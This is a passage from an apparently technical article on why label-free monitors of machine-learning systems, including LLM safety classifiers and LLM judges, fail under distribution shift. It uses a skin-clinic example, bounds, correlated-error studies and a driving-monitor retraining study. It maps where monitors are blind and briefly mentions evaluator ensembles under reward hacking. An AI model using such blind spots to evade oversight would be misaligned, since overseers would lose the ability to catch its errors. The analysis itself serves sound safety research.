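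For three of the four safety classifiers, this small classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, because each prompt was represented by 768 to 4,096 numbers and there were only a few hundred prompts. Every old prompt therefore looked completely unlike the new ones and got the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights change almost nothing. A low effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the usual warning sign, but here it is (300 × 0.1)² / (300 × 0.01) = 300, which suggests that all the old prompts are useful. For Llama Guard on reworded prompts, the share of cases in which the correct label was kept fell from 89% to about 18%, and reweighting raised it to only 19%.

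Compressing the activations to 32 numbers made perfect separation impossible. On one of the shifts, this raised the share from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma, another classifier. But a system that always abstains, by keeping both labels for every prompt, would reach 100%, and Leong did not measure the abstention rate. The old prompts were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so weighting the old prompts cannot show how often the classifier gives low scores to harmful ones.

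## Why some shifts defeat any monitor without labels

Better engineering could fix many of the earlier failures, such as those caused by a badly chosen threshold or a narrow set of corruptions. Other failures happen because everything the monitor can observe is consistent with both a safe situation and a harmful one, so no analysis of those observations can tell the two apart.

Suppose the skin clinic's classifier is wrong on 5% of photographs in March. Another 30% show moles just below the size that warrants a biopsy, and the classifier correctly outputs "send home" for all of them. In world A, nothing changes in April. In world B, dermatologists lower the size limit in April, so the clinic should now refer all of these moles. The classifier still outputs "send home" for them, and its error rate rises to 35%. The photographs, the classifier's outputs and its internal activations are the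 same in both worlds.

A label-free monitor therefore gives the same estimate, e, in both. Its errors in the two worlds are |e − 5| and |e − 35| percentage points, and for any e

|e − 5| + |e − 35| ≥ 30

so at least one of them is 15 points or more. The best compromise is 20%, which is off by 15 points in each world. A monitor that picks its estimate at random does no better, because its average errors in the two worlds still add up to at least 30. A million more unlabelled photographs wouldn't help, but 20 randomly chosen labels usually would. The clinic would expect one error among them in world A and seven in world B. If it raised an alarm at four or more, the chance of a false alarm would be 1.6% and the chance of a miss 4.4%.

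Alarms without labels have the same problem. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of batches in world A, it detects the harm in only 5% of batches in world B. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives a more general limit for monitors that examine one case at a time:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much safe and unsafe cases differ in what the monitor observes. If they look the same, TV is 0 and the limit is 50%, which is no better than guessing. If 20% of unsafe photographs have glare, no safe ones do, and the two groups otherwise look the same, TV is 0.2 and the limit is 60%.

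*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested a change like the one in world B. All its label-free indicators changed by exactly zero, as they had to, because none of them uses the labels.

### Two kinds of shift with the same photographs

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If the classifier can be any function, we can determine its accuracy on new data only if the old data and the new inputs fit just one P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose they fit two. Wherever the two relations differ, a classifier could give the label that is less likely under the first than under the second. Its error rate would be higher under the first relation, but the available data would be the same under both, so we couldn't tell from them which error rate is correct. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier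 is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier.

Knowing that the shift is one of two familiar kinds may not be enough either. Suppose the clinic's classifier refers moles with irregular edges and sends the rest home, with these results on 1,000 old patients:

| | Melanoma | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular edge, referred | 160 | 80 |
| Regular edge, sent home | 40 | 720 |

The share of irregular moles then rises from 24% to 45%. Under covariate shift, a third of irregular moles are still harmless, and about 5% of regular ones are still melanomas. Under label shift, a fifth of melanomas still have regular edges and a tenth of harmless moles still have irregular ones, so melanomas must have risen from 20% of patients to 50%. The two explanations give different error rates:

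| Kind of shift | Needless referrals | Missed melanomas | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 15.0% | 2.9% | 17.9% |
| Label shift | 5.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The totals are fairly close, but under label shift the classifier misses more than three times as many melanomas. Garg and colleagues use a similar example with two bell curves and state that the totals differ for every classifier, but their proof has a sign error. The totals can be equal, for instance when the classes were equally common in the old data and the classifier's boundary lies halfway between the curves. The impossibility result still holds because it needs only one classifier whose totals differ.

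### Assumptions that restore an answer

Every label-free estimate depends on an assumption about the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an unchanged P(Y|X) as the common assumption. The table lists four assumptions and, for each, a change at the clinic that would violate it.

| Assumption | How to estimate the risk | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
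| Only input frequencies change, and no new kinds of input appear | Give old labelled cases more weight if their inputs have become more common | Dermatologists lower the size limit |
| Only class frequencies change | Infer the new class frequencies from the unlabelled inputs, then reweight the old cases by class | A new camera tints every photograph |
| Confidence is related to errors as before | Use average thresholded confidence | The classifier is confidently wrong about photographs with glare |
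| Simulated shifts resemble the real one | Train a monitor on corrupted copies | The real photographs have glare and the copies don't |

The clinic generally can't use the photographs to choose a row. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

The condition about new inputs in the first row is essential. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies how to train a classifier for new data with labels only from old data. In one of its examples, each input is a number between 0 and 1. The old inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny step, and their correct answer is always 0. The new inputs are the even multiples, so any range of numbers contains almost the same share of both sets. The correct answer could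 be 0 for all the new inputs or 1 for all of them, and covariate shift holds either way because no input occurs in both sets. A deployed model that always answers 0 has a risk of either 0% or 100% on the new inputs, so any label-free estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two cases.

The example is contrived, but photographs also hardly ever repeat exactly. In practice we expect similar photographs to have the same diagnosis, which is a further assumption. Ben-David and colleagues cite a bound that makes it explicit:

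change in error rate ≤ d + λ

Here d measures how different the old and new inputs are, and engineers can estimate it without labels. λ is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new data that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve. Nobody can measure λ without labels for the new inputs. In world B, d is 0 because the photographs haven't changed. But λ is at least 30 points, because any classifier is wrong about each borderline mole under either the old size limit or the new one.

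They also show that reweighting can backfire. In two tasks with the same old data and the same new inputs, reweighting the old cases produces a nearly perfect classifier in the first task and one that is almost always wrong in the second. Training without reweighting would have worked very well in the second task.

Larger samples can help under covariate shift, but the size needed may be unrealistic. Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled.

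### When only input frequencies change

If a shift changes only how often each input occurs, we can bound how much worse a monitor gets. Let m(x) be the chance that the monitor is wrong about input x. The monitor's error rate in use is the average of m(x), weighted by how often each input occurs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) defines a neural network's error the same way.

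Write p_old(x) for the frequency of an input in the monitor's training data and p_new(x) for its frequency in use. Let W be the largest value of p_new(x)/p_old(x), so that p_new(x) ≤ W · p_old(x) for every input. Then

Σ p_new(x) m(x) ≤ W · Σ p_old(x) m(x)

The monitor's error in use is therefore at most W times its error on data like its training data. If that error is 8% and no input becomes more than five times as common, the monitor is wrong at most 40% of the time. At W = 12.5 the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. For an input that never occurs in the training data, p_old(x) is 0 and there is no bound.

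The worst case can happen when a monitor's errors are concentrated in one kind of input and that kind becomes more common. Suppose the clinic's monitor is wrong about every photograph with hair across the mole and right about all others. If these photographs rise from 8% to 40% of the total, the monitor's error rate also rises from 8% to 40%. If its errors were spread evenly over all kinds of photographs, its error rate would stay at 8%.

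The York traffic-sign monitor also had an error of 8% over 25 equally common combinations of haze and blur. On a day when every image has the same combination, W is 25 and the bound is useless. The monitor could have been wrong about every image in two of the combinations and still have scored 92%. Results for each combination would be more informative than the average.

### Rare errors

As the clinic's 1,000 test photographs showed, a smaller share of a monitor's warnings are right when errors are rarer. In general, suppose a monitor flags 90% of bad outputs (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of good ones unflagged (its specificity). If b is the share of outputs that are bad, then

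share of warnings that are right = 0.90b / (0.90b + 0.05(1 − b))

For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| Bad outputs | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

For half the warnings to be right when 1% of outputs are bad, the specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.1%.

An operator also can't estimate the number of bad outputs from the number of warnings, because a new camera can raise the false-alarm rate, as in the earlier example of the tinted photographs.

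### Errors that the model and the monitor share

A monitor's own error rate also doesn't determine how many bad outputs get past it. Let p₁ be the deployed model's error rate, p₂ the monitor's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Both are wrong on this share of cases:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of cases and the monitor on 5%. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.5% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both fail on about 2.5%, and if the monitor is wrong only when the model is also wrong, both fail on 5%. A monitor that shares the model's training data or architecture may have learned the same misleading cues, which would raise the correlation. Training the monitor on the model's recorded errors should lower the correlation on familiar inputs, but it can't correct for conditions missing from both training sets.

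Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study pairs of language models that judge whether the same claims are true. They tested 15 models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. They compared the models' own answers with probes that read the models' activations, after adjusting the answers to accept as many claims as the probes did. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was 13.3% with the answers and 9.1% with the probes. The probes' errors were about as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 and 0.25), so the probes did better because they were more accurate.

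Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it would be better for an operator to measure a particular pair than to rely on the models coming from different companies.

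Results from older models support the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on questions with three wrong options. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

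Adding more judges doesn't reveal an error that all of them make, just as Detectron and D3M can't detect a mistake that all their candidate models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that the judges' scores and disagreement can't identify such an error without an outside reference or further assumptions.

A logical consistency check can supply some of that outside information. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. In one illustration, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check therefore proves that at least 6% of the pairs contain a shared error. It misses the other 4 because both models accept only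 the false claim, which can't be distinguished from accepting only the true one without labels.

They also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that both models accept. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

### When further training weakens the monitor

Retraining the deployed model changes which errors remain, so it can make an unchanged monitor less effective. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a neural network that drove a simulated car. The monitor was a hand-written program that detected obstacles with lidar, a laser sensor, and braked. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 test scenarios. They then replayed the drives with the monitor and counted how many crashes it prevented.

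The table compares the second and fifth versions.

| Traffic | Network | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

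In heavier traffic, the fifth version of the network crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. If Terrosi and colleagues had assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes, they would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by an average of 39% across four traffic conditions.

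The network still drove very badly, and the study followed only one training run. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and do not estimate how common it is. Their monitor was not learned, but a learned monitor trained on an old model's errors could have the same problem. They recommend testing the model and monitor together after every change to the model.

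### Diverse monitors, held-out corruptions and refusal

One response to these limits is to make the monitor more diverse by giving it a new source of information. The two-world argument applies only when both worlds look the same to the monitor, and new information can reveal a difference. A program that checks the current biopsy guidelines can distinguish world A from world B, while a second network that reads the same photographs can't. Diversity isn't always enough, though, since the simulated car's monitor had its own sensor and still became less effective.

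Engineers can also hold out whole types of corruption for testing, as Pham and colleagues did with surgical video. This is a much better test than new images with familiar corruptions, but the number of types is usually small. If a monitor passes on all six held-out types, up to 39% of all possible types could still defeat it, at 95% confidence, even if the six were chosen at random. Real tests use the corruptions that engineers thought of, so the share that defeats the monitor could be higher.

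When an input falls outside the tested range, the monitor can withhold a verdict and pass the case to a person or a backup system. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) proves that withholding a verdict is sometimes unavoidable for monitors that collect evidence from several computers and have a deadline. If a message goes missing, a safe run and a violation can look identical, so a monitor that must always decide in time will sometimes be wrong. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) reaches a similar result for systems that decide whether an action is safe, in cases where two different states produce nearly the same observations.

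Monitors that refuse inputs also reject some correct outputs, and the runway monitors together rejected 39% of them. Refusing unusual inputs doesn't help in world B, where every photograph looks ordinary. To be safe there without labels, the monitor would have to refuse borderline moles in world A too, where the classifier is right about them.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for classifiers that can list several possible labels when they are unsure. Without labels from deployment, a rule that is reliable in two such worlds has to give needlessly long lists in one of them. For the clinic's list to include the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of melanomas and 90% of harmless moles, with 95% confidence, their method needs at least 42 labelled cases of each before it can rule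 anything out. If one patient in 50 has a melanoma, the clinic would have to examine about 2,100 randomly chosen patients to find 42 melanomas.
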